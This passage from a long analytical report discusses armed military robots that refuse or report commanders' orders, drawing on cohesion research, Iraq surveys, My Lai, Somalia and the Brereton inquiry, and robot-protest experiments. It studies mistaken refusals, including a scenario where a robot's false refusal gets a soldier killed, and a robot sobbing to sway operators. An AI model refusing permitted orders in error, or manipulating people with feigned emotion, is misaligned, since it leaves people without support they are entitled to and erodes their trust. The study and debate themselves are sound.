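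One reply is that a robot is equipment and holds no rank. Nobody thinks less of an officer when a rangefinder shows that a target is too far away. The comparison works for a refusal that gives a physical reason, such as a blocked line of fire. It works less well when the robot says that an order is unlawful, because soldiers may hear that as an accusation against the officer. The accusation could be more convincing because the robot has no personal quarrel with her.

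Much of the effect on the squad depends on how the robot words its objection. If it reports that there are people on the top floor, the leader learns something she didn't know and can change her order without admitting that she did anything wrong. Her soldiers may even think better of her for changing it. If she still insists on the attack, they may well trust her less, but her decision would be the cause. Hepworth and colleagues cite Australian doctrine in which trust between a commander and subordinates is mutual and helps to set an organisation's ethical tone. A leader who orders a crime damages that trust whether or not a robot is present.

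The robot could avoid embarrassing the leader by warning her privately through an earpiece. But if she then told her soldiers to fire on the building themselves, they would do so without knowing who was inside. Warning the whole squad protects both the people in the building and the soldiers who don't want to kill them, though a private warning seems better when the robot may be wrong and the leader needs a moment to check.

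### Reliability and loyalty

*How much trust is enough?*, a guide to military ethics, gives a common definition of trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable because of positive expectations about another's "intentions or behaviour". Soldiers usually have expectations about both with a comrade, but they can have expectations about a machine's behaviour without having any about its intentions. The guide also describes a kind of trust that rests on consistent and reliable behaviour, which a soldier can have in a radio.

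Hepworth and colleagues apply this distinction to mission command, which depends on mutual trust. They conclude that mutual trust does not apply to machines, because the vehicle in their story cannot trust the soldiers. But the commander can have "functional confidence" that the vehicle will do certain things within certain bounds. They think this one-way trust could be enough for the evacuation if the vehicle is reliable and humans oversee it. The wounded man's friends are uneasy as the vehicle takes him away, but they accept it because carrying him themselves would put more people in danger.

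Other descriptions of trust in military machines also leave loyalty out. RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes trust in AI as expectations about its behaviour that don't refer to intentions or morality. It adds that performance won't secure trust unless military culture and leadership also change. Lushenko (2024) reports in *Trust but verify* that US service members' trust in AI partners depends on technical specifications, apparent effectiveness and regulatory oversight. That oversight comes from outside the squad, so soldiers may not see outside rules in themselves as a betrayal.

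Loyalty matters most in situations nobody planned for. A soldier trusts a loyal comrade to try to help even when neither has trained for what is happening. Testing can't give her the same confidence in a machine, and Arkin's governor holds fire whenever no stored obligation covers the situation. The Association of the United States Army quotes the security scholar Robert Bunker, who writes that machines do not "understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". A robot that a commander sends to its destruction has not chosen to risk anything for the squad.

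A refusal can feel like disloyalty, then, only if soldiers already see the robot as a member of the group. They may see it that way even though it was never a comrade and can't betray anyone. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that follows the platoon sergeant around because of a quirk in its reward function, the part of the software that scores its choices. The platoon could easily conclude that the vehicle has bonded with the sergeant and start treating it like a military dog. Those soldiers might take a refusal much harder than soldiers who saw the vehicle as a truck.

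Engineers may make this more likely. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (2022) anticipates that autonomous agents, which soldiers once saw only as tools, may eventually become interdependent team members. An army that introduces a robot as a teammate can't expect its soldiers to shrug off a refusal on the grounds that the robot is only equipment. Giving the robot a plain name and describing accurately what it does might prevent some of the disappointment.

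Soldiers can trust someone who has duties beyond the squad. A medic must treat wounded enemies as well as friends, and soldiers still rely on the medic. But the medic has probably earned their trust by sharing their danger. A robot would have to earn it in some other way, most likely by being useful and by being right when it refuses.

### The squad below the apartment building

Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a dilemma recounted by an American colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting at US soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building, and the soldiers don't know whether there are civilians inside. They can destroy the building with artillery or an air strike, go in and aim directly at the fighters, or withdraw.

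Now the squad also has a robot armed with a small missile that would stop the shooting from the roof but bring down the top floor. The squad is pinned down behind a wall, and its leader tells the robot to fire. The scenario then has three versions.

In one version, the robot's radar detects nine people on the top floor. The robot refuses the order and tells the leader why. In this version, the squad can still pull back under cover of smoke, so killing nine civilians would be excessive and the refusal is right. The leader withdraws her squad.

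In another, the robot declines and gives the same reason, but the building is empty. The robot's radar has mistaken curtains moving in the wind for people. A soldier dies while the leader is trying to get an override.

In the last case, the nine people are there, the robot declines and gives a reason, and the squad withdraws. That evening, a record of the leader's order reaches headquarters.

| Possible harm | Right refusal, with a reason | False refusal | Right refusal, then a report |
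|---|---|---|---|
| The squad loses support under fire | Yes, but it had no claim to this attack | Yes, and a soldier dies | Yes, but it had no claim to this attack |
| The robot acts as an informer | No | No | Yes |
| The refusal undercuts the leader | Possibly, if the squad hears it | At first, until the facts vindicate her | Possibly, and again when headquarters reviews her order |
| The robot seems loyal to outsiders | Possibly | Possibly | Probably |

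The soldiers behind the wall don't know all the facts that the table gives for the three versions. When the robot declines, they can't tell a right refusal from a false one, because in both cases they are under fire, they have asked for help, and the robot has reported people on the top floor. Their reaction will depend mainly on what they have seen the robot do before. If unlawful orders are rare, most of the refusals they have seen may have been mistakes, as in the invented example of 1,000 orders.

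A correct refusal can therefore damage trust as much as a mistaken one if nobody confirms that it was correct. The squad pulls back, the nine people leave during the night, and the soldiers remember only that the robot refused to shoot. The leader can act on the reason the robot gave, but that reason doesn't prove to her soldiers that the people existed.

The robot's report does a different kind of damage from its refusal. The leader gave her order under fire and in good faith, without knowing about the nine people. If headquarters treats the record as evidence against her, she may be slower to ask for fire next time, even when she is entitled to it. She would then be like the soldier in Lin and colleagues' argument, who withholds justified help because a robot is watching.

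Her squad might become closer, because its members now share a grievance against the robot and the people who read its reports. That would raise social cohesion, but the squad might be less willing to carry out the next mission. Whether this would make them worse soldiers depends on what holds units together in combat.

### Designs that would separate the harms

The most direct way to remove the informer is to build a robot that refuses but sends no report. The leader below the apartment building could then ask without fear. But the robot would no longer deter soldiers from committing crimes with their own weapons, and two people could override a refusal and destroy the building without leaving a record. Engineers also wouldn't learn about false refusals, such as those caused by mistaking curtains for people, so they couldn't correct the errors behind them.

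Arkin's design is a compromise. The message to military lawyers that he described to Communications of the ACM is sent only after an override, so if a leader accepted a refusal, the report in the last version would never reach headquarters. But when a refusal is false, some leaders will leave their squads exposed for too long because they hesitate to override it and send their names to the lawyers.

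An army could instead issue an obedient robot that records everything. It would never withhold fire on legal grounds or contradict the leader in public. But the soldiers would still have an informer among them, and the nine people on the top floor would be dead before anyone watched the recording.

An army could also keep the robot out of the squad and let soldiers request its fire from a distance, as they do with artillery. Squads already have requests for distant support refused. In Hepworth and colleagues' story, the commander first asks for an aircraft to collect the wounded man, but the people at the other end decline because enemy missiles make the flight too dangerous, so the soldiers turn to the vehicle instead. A robot several streets away would be less likely to seem like a comrade who had let them down, and it couldn't film their conversations. But it would have a worse view of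 the building and might make more mistakes.

The robot could also offer other help when it refuses. Because it has no need to protect itself, it could drive into the open to draw fire or lay smoke while the squad pulls back. This would reduce the danger to the soldiers and might build more trust than any explanation of the law. Commanders may be reluctant to risk the robot this way, since Lin and colleagues put the price of a military robot at $100,000 to millions of dollars.

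Finally, an army could have the robot save a short recording of what its sensors detected when it refused, and show it to the squad before anyone at headquarters asks for it. A commander could still open the recording if someone alleged a crime. Soldiers who saw nine people on the top floor would have a reason to believe the robot next time. If they saw that the robot had mistaken curtains for people, they could report the error to the engineers.

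## Studies of soldiers: cohesion, obedience and the reporting of crimes

The argument about squad cohesion assumes that soldiers fight well because they trust one another, and that anyone who refuses an order or reports a crime damages that trust. Since the Second World War, social scientists have studied what makes soldiers fight, but they know much less about what happens to a unit when a member refuses an order or reports a crime. Most of the evidence on this comes from surveys asking soldiers whether they would report a comrade, and from inquiries into crimes that came to light.

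### Friendship and the job

The idea that soldiers fight for their comrades owes much to Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, two sociologists who had worked in Allied psychological warfare. In *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948), they used interrogations of German prisoners and captured documents to explain why German soldiers kept fighting when they were clearly losing. They concluded that most soldiers cared less about Nazi ideology than about the small group around them. A soldier usually fought on as long as his squad or platoon held together and he felt accepted in it, and deserters were often men who had never fitted in.

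The historian Omer Bartov disputes this account for the eastern front. In *Hitler's Army* (1991), he argues that divisions there lost men so quickly that few groups of comrades survived, yet the remaining soldiers kept fighting. He attributes this to ideology and to brutal discipline, under which the army executed thousands of its own men. Officers punished desertion harshly but often ignored crimes against civilians and prisoners, and Bartov thinks these crimes gave soldiers an outlet. The historian Thomas Kühne argues in *Belonging and Genocide* (2010) that taking part in crimes together strengthened the soldiers' comradeship. If he is right, a machine that stopped a squad from committing crimes might weaken the squad's comradeship, but no army should want to preserve comradeship that depends on crimes.

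Later psychologists separated liking one's comrades (social cohesion) from sharing their commitment to a goal (task cohesion), which Shils and Janowitz had not done. In *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance* (1994), Brian Mullen and Carolyn Copper combined the results of 49 studies and found that cohesive groups performed slightly better. Most of the advantage came from commitment to the task, while liking and group pride added little. Success also predicted later cohesion more strongly than the reverse. Many of the groups were not military, and none of the studies could reproduce the danger of combat.

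Later reviews found a larger role for friendship. In *Cohesion and Performance in Groups* (2003), Daniel Beal and colleagues found that members' liking for one another, commitment to the task and pride in the group were each associated with better performance. The link was stronger when members depended closely on each other's work, as soldiers in a squad do. In *Modeling Reciprocal Team Cohesion–Performance Relationships* (2015), John Mathieu and colleagues found that cohesion and performance influenced each other over time.

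These results suggest that a squad could resent a robot and still fight well, provided its members agreed on the mission and the robot helped them carry it out. They also suggest that false refusals, in which the robot rejects a lawful order, are more dangerous than correct ones. If success builds cohesion, a robot whose false refusals often make missions fail will probably weaken the squad, even if nobody thinks of it as disloyal. A squad that grows closer through a shared grievance against the robot will not necessarily fight better.

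### What soldiers in Iraq said they fought for

After the invasion of Iraq, Leonard Wong and colleagues at the US Army War College interviewed American soldiers who had just been in combat, journalists who had travelled with the troops, and Iraqi prisoners. *Why They Fight* (2003) reports that the Americans most often said they had kept fighting for each other. They felt responsible for their comrades and trusted their comrades to protect them. Many also mentioned freeing the Iraqis as a reason. The Iraqi prisoners described few such bonds and said they had fought because they feared punishment by their own government.

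In *Does Social Cohesion Determine Motivation in Combat?* (2006), Robert MacCoun, Elizabeth Kier and Aaron Belkin rejected the emphasis on emotional bonds and argued that decades of research pointed to task cohesion instead. The interviews could not overturn that research, because Wong and colleagues had not measured how well units fought or compared close units with less close ones, and because people are often wrong about their own motives. Wong defended the importance of soldiers' bonds in a reply in the same journal.

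The criticism of the method seems right. A soldier who says she fought for her friends may mean that she liked them, or that they would have died if she hadn't done her job. But an interview can show what soldiers value even if it can't show what makes them effective. The soldiers Wong interviewed valued knowing that someone was watching their backs, so they would have reason to dislike a robot that might not.

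Anthony King offers another explanation of cohesion in *The Word of Command* (2006), based partly on his study of Britain's Royal Marines. He argues that soldiers work together under fire because they have practised the same drills and use the same commands, so even men who hardly know each other can fight as a unit. A robot would fit more easily into this kind of cohesion than into one based on friendship. The squad would need to rehearse what to do when the robot refuses an order, as soldiers rehearse what to do when a machine gun jams.

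The exchange between Wong and his critics also had a political background. Defenders of the US military's ban on openly gay personnel had argued that lifting it would damage social cohesion. Belkin was a prominent opponent of the ban, which ended in September 2011. A year later Belkin and colleagues reported in *One Year Out* that the change had not harmed cohesion or readiness overall. This is a reason to be somewhat sceptical when officers predict that soldiers' discomfort with a new member will ruin a unit. But the prediction about gay soldiers rested on prejudice, whereas a soldier who objects to a robot's refusals is objecting to behaviour that could get her killed.

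### Cohesion is hard to separate from good leadership

The Army's Mental Health Advisory Team (2008) surveyed 2,195 soldiers in Iraq in 2007. Those who thought well of their unit's cohesion, readiness and leaders had fewer symptoms of acute stress at every level of combat exposure, and their stress rose less steeply as exposure increased. The team cited Shils and Janowitz to support the idea that good relationships within a unit protect soldiers.

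The survey combined cohesion, readiness and leadership into a single score because units that trust their leaders also tend to be cohesive and to feel well trained. It therefore can't show what would happen if a robot damaged cohesion but the leaders and the training stayed good. A squad with a trusted leader might cope better with an unpopular robot, or a refusal that undercut the leader might damage all three at once.

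### Who would report a comrade?

The 2006 survey that Arkin uses to argue for robots that report on soldiers came from the fourth Mental Health Advisory Team. *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General, 2006) says the team was set up at the request of the commanding general in Iraq. Its main job was to assess the troops' mental health. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that this was the first such team to include marines or examine ethical behaviour, which commanders wanted to understand in order to improve training.

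Between late August and early October 2006, 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines filled in anonymous questionnaires. The part on reporting began "I would report a unit member for" and listed several offences, including injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. Arkin's figures imply that 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines agreed that they would report that offence. *The Importance of Combat Ethics Training* (Clark, 2009) gives the same figure for soldiers, taken from slides of a briefing to the head of the Marine Corps. A subcommittee report on civilian casualties, quoted by Time, gives both figures.

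Fewer soldiers and marines would report lesser offences. *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Arkin, 2014) states that 43% of soldiers and 30% of marines would report a comrade for needlessly damaging or destroying private property.

The sources give different percentages for the soldiers and don't explain the difference. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, The Lancet, 2011) reports that 581 of the 1,320 soldiers, or 44%, would report a killing or injury. Leaving out soldiers who skipped the question would raise the percentage, but about 260 would have had to skip it to reach 55%, and no source gives such a number. Depending on the source, then, either a small majority or a minority of soldiers said they would report a comrade for the most serious crime on the list.

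For both figures, the people who "did not agree" that they would report include those who chose the neutral answer on a five-point scale, so they would not necessarily all cover up a crime. Officials also told the Associated Press that they had chosen the units with the most exposure to combat, so the results don't represent the whole force. And soldiers may be more or less willing to report someone they live with than they said on the questionnaire.

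The survey is good evidence for Arkin's view that armies can't rely on soldiers to report each other, but weaker evidence for the objection that a reporting robot would destroy trust. Its questions covered what soldiers would do, but not how they would treat a comrade who reported. Loyalty is only one possible reason for silence. The subcommittee report quoted by Time also lists a belief that the action was justified, fear for one's career, and ignorance. A robot that explained the rules might help with ignorance, and one that sent the report itself would spare soldiers the career risk.

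General David Petraeus, who commanded the coalition forces in Iraq, responded with a letter to the troops in May 2007. The U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards* quotes him as saying that "Adherence to our values distinguishes us from our enemy." He acknowledged the bonds between soldiers who fight together, but told them not to let those bonds stop them from speaking up. Some critics fear that a robot would speak up in the same way.

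### An hour of training and a large change

If loyalty determined soldiers' attitudes to reporting crimes, training would do little to change those attitudes. Warner and colleagues tested a training programme in a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers on a fifteen-month deployment to Iraq. Senior leaders taught the leaders below them, who taught their own subordinates, until everyone had taken part. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, soldiers watched short scenes from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed them with their own leaders. The leaders presented investigations as a way to confirm that soldiers had acted properly and to learn lessons, as well as to find wrongdoing.

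The researchers compared anonymous surveys of 397 soldiers before the training with surveys of 421 soldiers three to four months after it. The share who agreed that they had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond fell from 30% to 11%. Willingness to report rose for every offence.

| Would report a unit member for | All soldiers surveyed, 2006 | All soldiers surveyed, 2007 | Brigade before training | Brigade after training |
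|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% | 41% | 42% | 64% |
| Mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 34% | 36% | 59% |
| Stealing from a non-combatant | 38% | 34% | 37% | 62% |
| Needlessly destroying private property | 31% | 30% | 33% | 59% |
| Violating the rules of engagement | 36% | 35% | 37% | 62% |

Reported behaviour improved too. The share who said they had needlessly damaged or destroyed property fell from 13.6% to 5%, and the share who said they had seen a unit member mistreat a non-combatant fell from 8.6% to 2.9%. Fewer said they had hit or kicked a non-combatant, but that difference could have been due to chance.

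Warner and colleagues had no untrained brigade for comparison, and because the surveys were anonymous, they couldn't follow individual soldiers. They argue that time alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because in the 2007 survey soldiers who had been in Iraq longer reported more unethical behaviour and were less willing to report comrades.

Timing may still explain part of the fall in misconduct, though it would not obviously explain why so many more soldiers were willing to report it. The Mental Health Advisory Team found that reports of unethical behaviour rose for the first nine or ten months of a deployment and then declined, and that combat experience did not explain this pattern. The brigade answered its second survey at about the stage when the decline began.

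Soldiers may also have learned which answers their leaders wanted. Warner and colleagues think this unlikely because the survey was anonymous and came months after the training, but a soldier can learn the approved answer without being ready to act on it. Even after the training, more than a third didn't agree that they would report a killing or injury.

The share of soldiers willing to report a killing or injury rose by more than half. The researchers could have measured whether soldiers trusted one another less as a result, but they did not, and for the dispute over robots this is the most important missing measurement. The training materials listed high cohesion as a protection against unethical behaviour and poor cohesion as a warning sign, so the team clearly didn't expect cohesion and reporting to conflict. The results at least show that soldiers' attitudes to reporting can change quickly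 when their own leaders raise the subject, so an army that wanted a squad to accept a reporting robot would probably do better to start with the squad's leader than with the robot.

### Soldiers who could not shoot back

One result from the 2007 survey supports a different worry about refusal. Soldiers who had been in Iraq longer were more likely to report insulting or cursing at non-combatants. The Mental Health Advisory Team found nine combat experiences that could account for this, including having been in a threatening situation but unable to respond because of the rules of engagement.

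A robot that refuses to fire while its squad is under attack puts soldiers in much the same position, and they might take out their anger on the next civilians they meet. According to Arkin's summary of the 2006 survey, soldiers and marines with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically as those with low levels, and losing a team member was associated with more violations. If a false refusal led to a soldier's death, the robot could therefore contribute indirectly to the kind of crime it was built to prevent.

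The evidence for this is only a correlation. The other eight experiences include coming under sniper fire and handling human remains, and soldiers in dangerous places are likely to have had several of them. The survey cannot show whether being held back made anyone more abusive. Warner and colleagues found that overall exposure to combat was the strongest predictor of mistreating non-combatants, and that post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict it once they accounted for combat.

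### When one person refuses

Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience offer some evidence about whether one refusal encourages others. He told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In a standard version, 26 of 40 continued to the maximum. In *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (1965), he describes a version in which two other people, secretly working for him, refused to go on. Only 4 of 40 participants then continued to the maximum.

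This suggests that a robot's refusal might help a soldier who already doubts an order. But Milgram's participants were civilians who could walk out, and they had no comrades to protect. The people they saw refuse also seemed to be ordinary participants like themselves, and a soldier may not feel the same support from a machine.

The massacre at My Lai shows how little an individual refusal can achieve. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers of Charlie Company killed between 347 and 504 Vietnamese civilians. Some members of the company, including Michael Bernhardt and Robert Maples, refused to take part, but the killing continued because the soldiers who obeyed had enough weapons without them. Bernhardt later said that his captain told him not to write to his congressman about the massacre.

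Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot from another unit, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers. He persuaded other pilots to fly the group to safety and reported the killings to his superiors, which helped bring about an order to stop. Even so, the Army publicly described the operation as a victory over 128 enemy fighters. The truth came out only after Ron Ridenhour, a soldier who had heard about the massacre from men who were there, wrote to officials and members of Congress a year later.

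Thompson received a medal, but the citation described a crossfire that never happened and did not mention that the danger had come from American soldiers. When the massacre became public, Mendel Rivers, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that Thompson was the one who should be punished. Thompson received death threats. The Army awarded him the Soldier's Medal for the rescue in 1998, thirty years after the massacre. Lieutenant William Calley was the only soldier convicted for the massacre.

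Thompson's treatment supports the claim that people resent those who turn against their own side. But much of the hostility came from politicians and strangers after the publicity, so it is little evidence that his own crew trusted him less. Lawrence Colburn, his gunner, remained his friend and received the same medal at the same ceremony.

### Loyal units that hid crimes

The Canadian Airborne Regiment went to Somalia in 1992 on an international mission to protect relief supplies. On 16 March 1993 Canadian soldiers tortured Shidane Arone, a sixteen-year-old prisoner, and beat him to death. Other soldiers heard his screams or saw the abuse but did not stop it. Earlier that month Major Barry Armstrong, a military surgeon, had examined a Somali man whom the regiment's soldiers had shot, and reported that he appeared to have been finished off at close range. Canada disbanded the regiment in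 1995, and a public inquiry published its findings in 1997 as *Dishonoured Legacy*.

Donna Winslow, an anthropologist who interviewed members of the regiment for the inquiry, blamed part of the breakdown on excessive bonding. Her *Misplaced Loyalties* (1998) argues that soldiers were so loyal to their small group that they put it ahead of the regiment and the army, and would not inform on one another. The unit had strong social cohesion but failed at its task. A camera that weakened such loyalty might have improved the regiment.

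A larger inquiry examined Australia's special forces in Afghanistan. The judge Paul Brereton, whose report the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force published in November 2020, found credible information that Australian soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people. Some patrol commanders had allegedly ordered junior soldiers to shoot prisoners to get their first kill, a practice known as "blooding". Soldiers had also allegedly planted weapons or radios beside bodies to make the dead look like fighters. Brereton's findings, which are not criminal convictions, describe junior soldiers receiving the kind of order that the law requires them to refuse.

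Blooding would also have made it harder for a junior soldier to report anyone, since he had killed a prisoner himself. A robot's refusal to shoot the prisoner would not have prevented this, because the commander wanted the soldier to do it. The robot could have made a difference only by reporting or physically intervening.

In 2012 an Australian dog handler's helmet camera recorded a special forces soldier shooting an Afghan man lying in a field. Military investigators accepted that the shooting was self-defence. The public did not see the footage until the Australian Broadcasting Corporation broadcast it in 2020, and police charged a former soldier with the war crime of murder in 2023. Recording the suspected crime achieved very little while the people who had the footage did not pass it on. A robot's recordings would deter soldiers only if they expected someone outside the unit to see the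 footage.

### What happens to an informer

Many of the people who exposed the crimes in these cases were outside the group that committed them. Thompson flew for another unit, Ridenhour had not been at My Lai, and Armstrong was a doctor. The Australian inquiry followed a study of special forces culture by Samantha Crompvoets, a civilian sociologist. This pattern fits the idea that closeness discourages reporting, but it may be misleading, because crimes that an insider reported early and officers dealt with quietly are less likely to become famous.

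In the brigade that Warner and colleagues studied, 20 of the 397 soldiers questioned before the training said they had stopped a fellow unit member from mistreating a non-combatant. Researchers could learn a good deal about the cohesion objection by asking such soldiers and the comrades they stopped how they got on afterwards, but Warner and colleagues did not ask. Neither the surveys nor the inquiries compare units in which someone refused or informed with similar units in which nobody did.

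Soldiers may also judge a robot differently from a human informer. They can blame a person for choosing an outsider over a friend, but a robot that reports every use of force has made no such choice. Soldiers might therefore forgive the robot more easily, but they might also find it harder to live with, because it won't make the exceptions they could hope for from a friend.

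## Surveys and experiments: how people respond when a machine refuses

How soldiers treat a comrade who disobeys or informs is only indirect evidence of how they would treat a machine. Researchers have gathered more direct evidence by asking people whether a military robot should be able to refuse orders, and by observing what people do when a robot objects to an instruction. Most participants were civilians, and none were in combat.

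### The Georgia Tech survey

Arkin's project for the US Army included an online survey about lethal robots, which Moshkina and Arkin report in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*. To recruit people, they advertised in robotics newsletters, at robotics conferences and on internet discussion groups, gave handouts to student officers at Georgia Tech, and got coverage in magazines such as the Economist and Der Spiegel. They also wrote to 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, but only 13 replied. When the survey closed in October 2007, 517 people had responded, and 430 of those responses were complete enough to analyze.

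Of the 430 respondents, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in military service and 69 in policymaking. The other 116 had none of these and counted as the general public. The first three groups overlap a good deal. Moshkina and Arkin report that 27% of the roboticists had a military background, which is about 63 people, or half of the military group. More than half of the policymakers had also worked in robotics. The military group's answers therefore came partly from roboticists who had served, and may differ from those of an infantry squad.

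In their survey, Moshkina and Arkin defined an autonomous robot as one that controls its own decisions, including those about lethal force. According to their 2008 paper on the roboticists' answers, they asked how far people agreed that such a robot should have the power to "refuse an order from a human commander it interprets to be unethical".

| Group | Strongly agree | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Strongly disagree | No opinion |
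|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 29% | 10% | 9% | 16% | 6% |
| Roboticists | 25% | 31% | 11% | 7% | 19% | 6% |
| Military | 35% | 25% | 9% | 12% | 15% | 5% |
| Policymakers | 29% | 20% | 7% | 17% | 19% | 7% |
| Public | 37% | 28% | 8% | 9% | 13% | 5% |

Overall, 59% agreed or strongly agreed. So did 60% of those with military experience, which is some evidence against the prediction that the military would reject the idea outright. Policymakers were the group least willing to allow refusal, with 49% agreeing and 36% disagreeing, although one caption in the original report mistakenly says it was the military. That 49% is only about 34 people, and if seven more had agreed, the policymakers would have matched the military group.

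The 2008 paper reports that 66% of roboticists agreed, but the original table shows 56%. Leaving out people with no opinion would raise the table's figure only to about 60%. The original report gives 66% for the general public, so the 2008 paper may have used that number by mistake.

The question also combined several issues. It covered any order the robot "interprets to be unethical", so it included both correct and mistaken refusals, and both lawful and unlawful orders. It didn't mention an override. Someone who thought a robot should refuse to shoot prisoners but shouldn't second-guess an air strike could not express that on a scale from agreement to disagreement.

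Moshkina and Arkin conclude that people may care more about a robot's ethical behaviour than about keeping it under human control, and Arkin repeated this in his final report to the Army. Other answers in the survey suggest that some of the support for refusal may instead come from distrust of armed machines. On average across four kinds of warfare, only 33% of respondents thought it acceptable for an autonomous robot to take a life, compared with 56% for a robot under a soldier's control and 68% for a soldier. Anyone who doesn't want an autonomous robot to kill has an obvious reason to let it refuse. The general public accepted such robots least and supported refusal most, and policymakers were the reverse. People who distrust a machine will also not want to depend on it in a fight.

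People who disliked the subject probably dropped out of the survey. Of the 87 who gave incomplete answers, 43% stopped at the questions about where it would be acceptable to use soldiers and lethal robots, and Moshkina and Arkin attribute this to discomfort. Those who finished were mostly men (89%) and mostly had a positive view of robots (86%).

Moshkina and Arkin ran statistical tests only on the roboticists, because they thought that group was least affected by how they had recruited people. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), roboticists raised in the United States averaged 3 on the refusal question, which is neutral, while those raised elsewhere averaged 2.29. Roboticists with more experience of firearms were also less willing to let a robot refuse, averaging 2.8 against 2.4 for those with less. Most American soldiers grew up in the United States and all handle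 firearms, so the 60% support in the military group may overstate support in an American squad.

If an autonomous robot killed someone in error, 41% of respondents would hold the robot itself significantly responsible, compared with 18% for a robot under a soldier's control. More people blamed senior officers and the designer. Soldiers who think a robot can be responsible may well blame one whose refusal leads to a comrade's death. The survey had no question about that situation, or about robots that record soldiers and report on them.

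Later studies of American service members, such as Lushenko's, concern trust, not refusal. In *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* (2019), Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed service members who direct air strikes from the ground. They found that these service members preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones, particularly when friendly troops were close to the enemy. Yet the drones had human crews whom the soldiers could reach by radio, and had never refused them anything. Keeping a robot that refuses orders several streets away from its squad might therefore prevent it from informing on the soldiers but not gain their trust.

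### A robot that pleads for its tower

Briggs and Scheutz, who built the Nao robot that would not walk off an edge, also studied whether a robot's objections can change a person's mind. They published the experiment in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (2014) and described it again in Scientific American in 2017. Participants had to command a Nao to knock down three towers of coloured cans. As each participant came in, the robot was finishing the red tower and said it was proud of its work.

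The robot obeyed every command from some participants, but objected when others told it to knock down the red tower. After the first order it said it had only just built the tower, after the second it said it had worked hard on it, and after the third it knelt, made sobbing noises and begged. If the participant gave the order a fourth time, the robot obeyed.

Everyone who had the obedient robot made it destroy the red tower. Of the 23 people who had the protesting robot, 12 left the tower standing. Because so few people took part, the share who would leave it standing in a larger group could plausibly be anywhere from a third to about 70%. Most of those who heard the protests felt some discomfort about giving the order, but their level of discomfort was a poor predictor of whether they left the tower standing.

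The robot in this experiment objected but left the final decision to the person, as a warning system would. About half the participants withdrew an instruction even though only some cans were at stake, which is encouraging for people who want military robots to warn rather than block. It is discouraging that the other half insisted.

It's hard to say which way the result would shift in a war. The participants lost nothing by sparing the tower, whereas a squad leader under fire has a strong reason to repeat her order. But the danger to nine people on the top floor is a much better reason to stop than a robot's expressed pride in its work.

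The protest relied on feelings that the robot didn't have, and Briggs and Scheutz discuss the ethical problem of influencing people in this way. An army would also have a practical problem, because participants met the robot only once, but a squad would live with it for months and learn that it was programmed to sob. Soldiers who had learned to ignore the sobbing might also ignore the robot's report that there were people upstairs.

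Military robots usually look like vehicles, so it matters whether the protest worked because a Nao resembles a small child. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014) had participants command either a small humanoid robot or one without a human shape, and both robots protested. Appearance had no significant effect on how participants behaved or on how much agency (the capacity to think and act for oneself) they attributed to the robot. These initial results suggest that soldiers might also respond to an objection from a tracked vehicle, though a small study can easily miss a real difference.

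### How a robot should phrase its refusal

In *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), Ryan Blake Jackson, Ruchen Wen and Tom Williams argue that the force of a refusal should match the seriousness of the request. In their experiment, people judged mismatched replies to be too polite, too direct or too harsh, and liked the robot less. A squad's robot should therefore use different words with a leader who doesn't know about the people upstairs than with one who orders it to shoot prisoners. A rebuke would humiliate the first leader for an honest mistake, while a mild reply might sound to the second like a technical problem she could work around.

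Many robots respond to an unclear instruction by asking what the person meant, and may do so before checking whether the instruction is acceptable. Jackson and Williams found in *Language-Capable Robots May Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019) that when a robot asked such a question about an unethical request, people took it as a sign that the robot was willing to comply, and became more inclined to think the act itself was permissible.

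This suggests a risk in designs where the robot asks for confirmation. If the squad leader orders an attack and the robot replies "Which floor?", its question may reassure her that the attack is lawful. Grimal and Pollard's robot, which asks what "by any means necessary" means, would run the same risk unless it added that it would not torture anyone. The remedy seems simple, since the robot only has to state its objection before it asks the question.

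In both studies people judged how a robot talked, but a soldier who needs covering fire may not care how tactfully the robot refuses.

### The disobedience benchmark

Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, used a small survey to build the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym, a simulation in which software can practise refusing. The simulation has no military content, but it is one of the few attempts to score safety and trust together.

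They began with 54 people, most of them in Ukraine, with an average age of 22. Each read ten short scenarios in which someone gives a robot a clearly risky instruction, such as a supervisor telling it to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. For each scenario, the participant rated one randomly chosen response, in which the robot obeyed, refused while expressing concern for people's safety, or refused and suggested a safer way to do the job, such as fetching a dolly.

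Participants rated their trust in the obedient robot at an average of 2.84 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.11 for the robot that expressed concern and 6.20 for the one that suggested an alternative. They also considered suggesting an alternative the safest response. The researchers asked participants how much they would blame the robot if something went wrong, and used the answers to fit a formula that predicts blame from the type of response and the level of risk.

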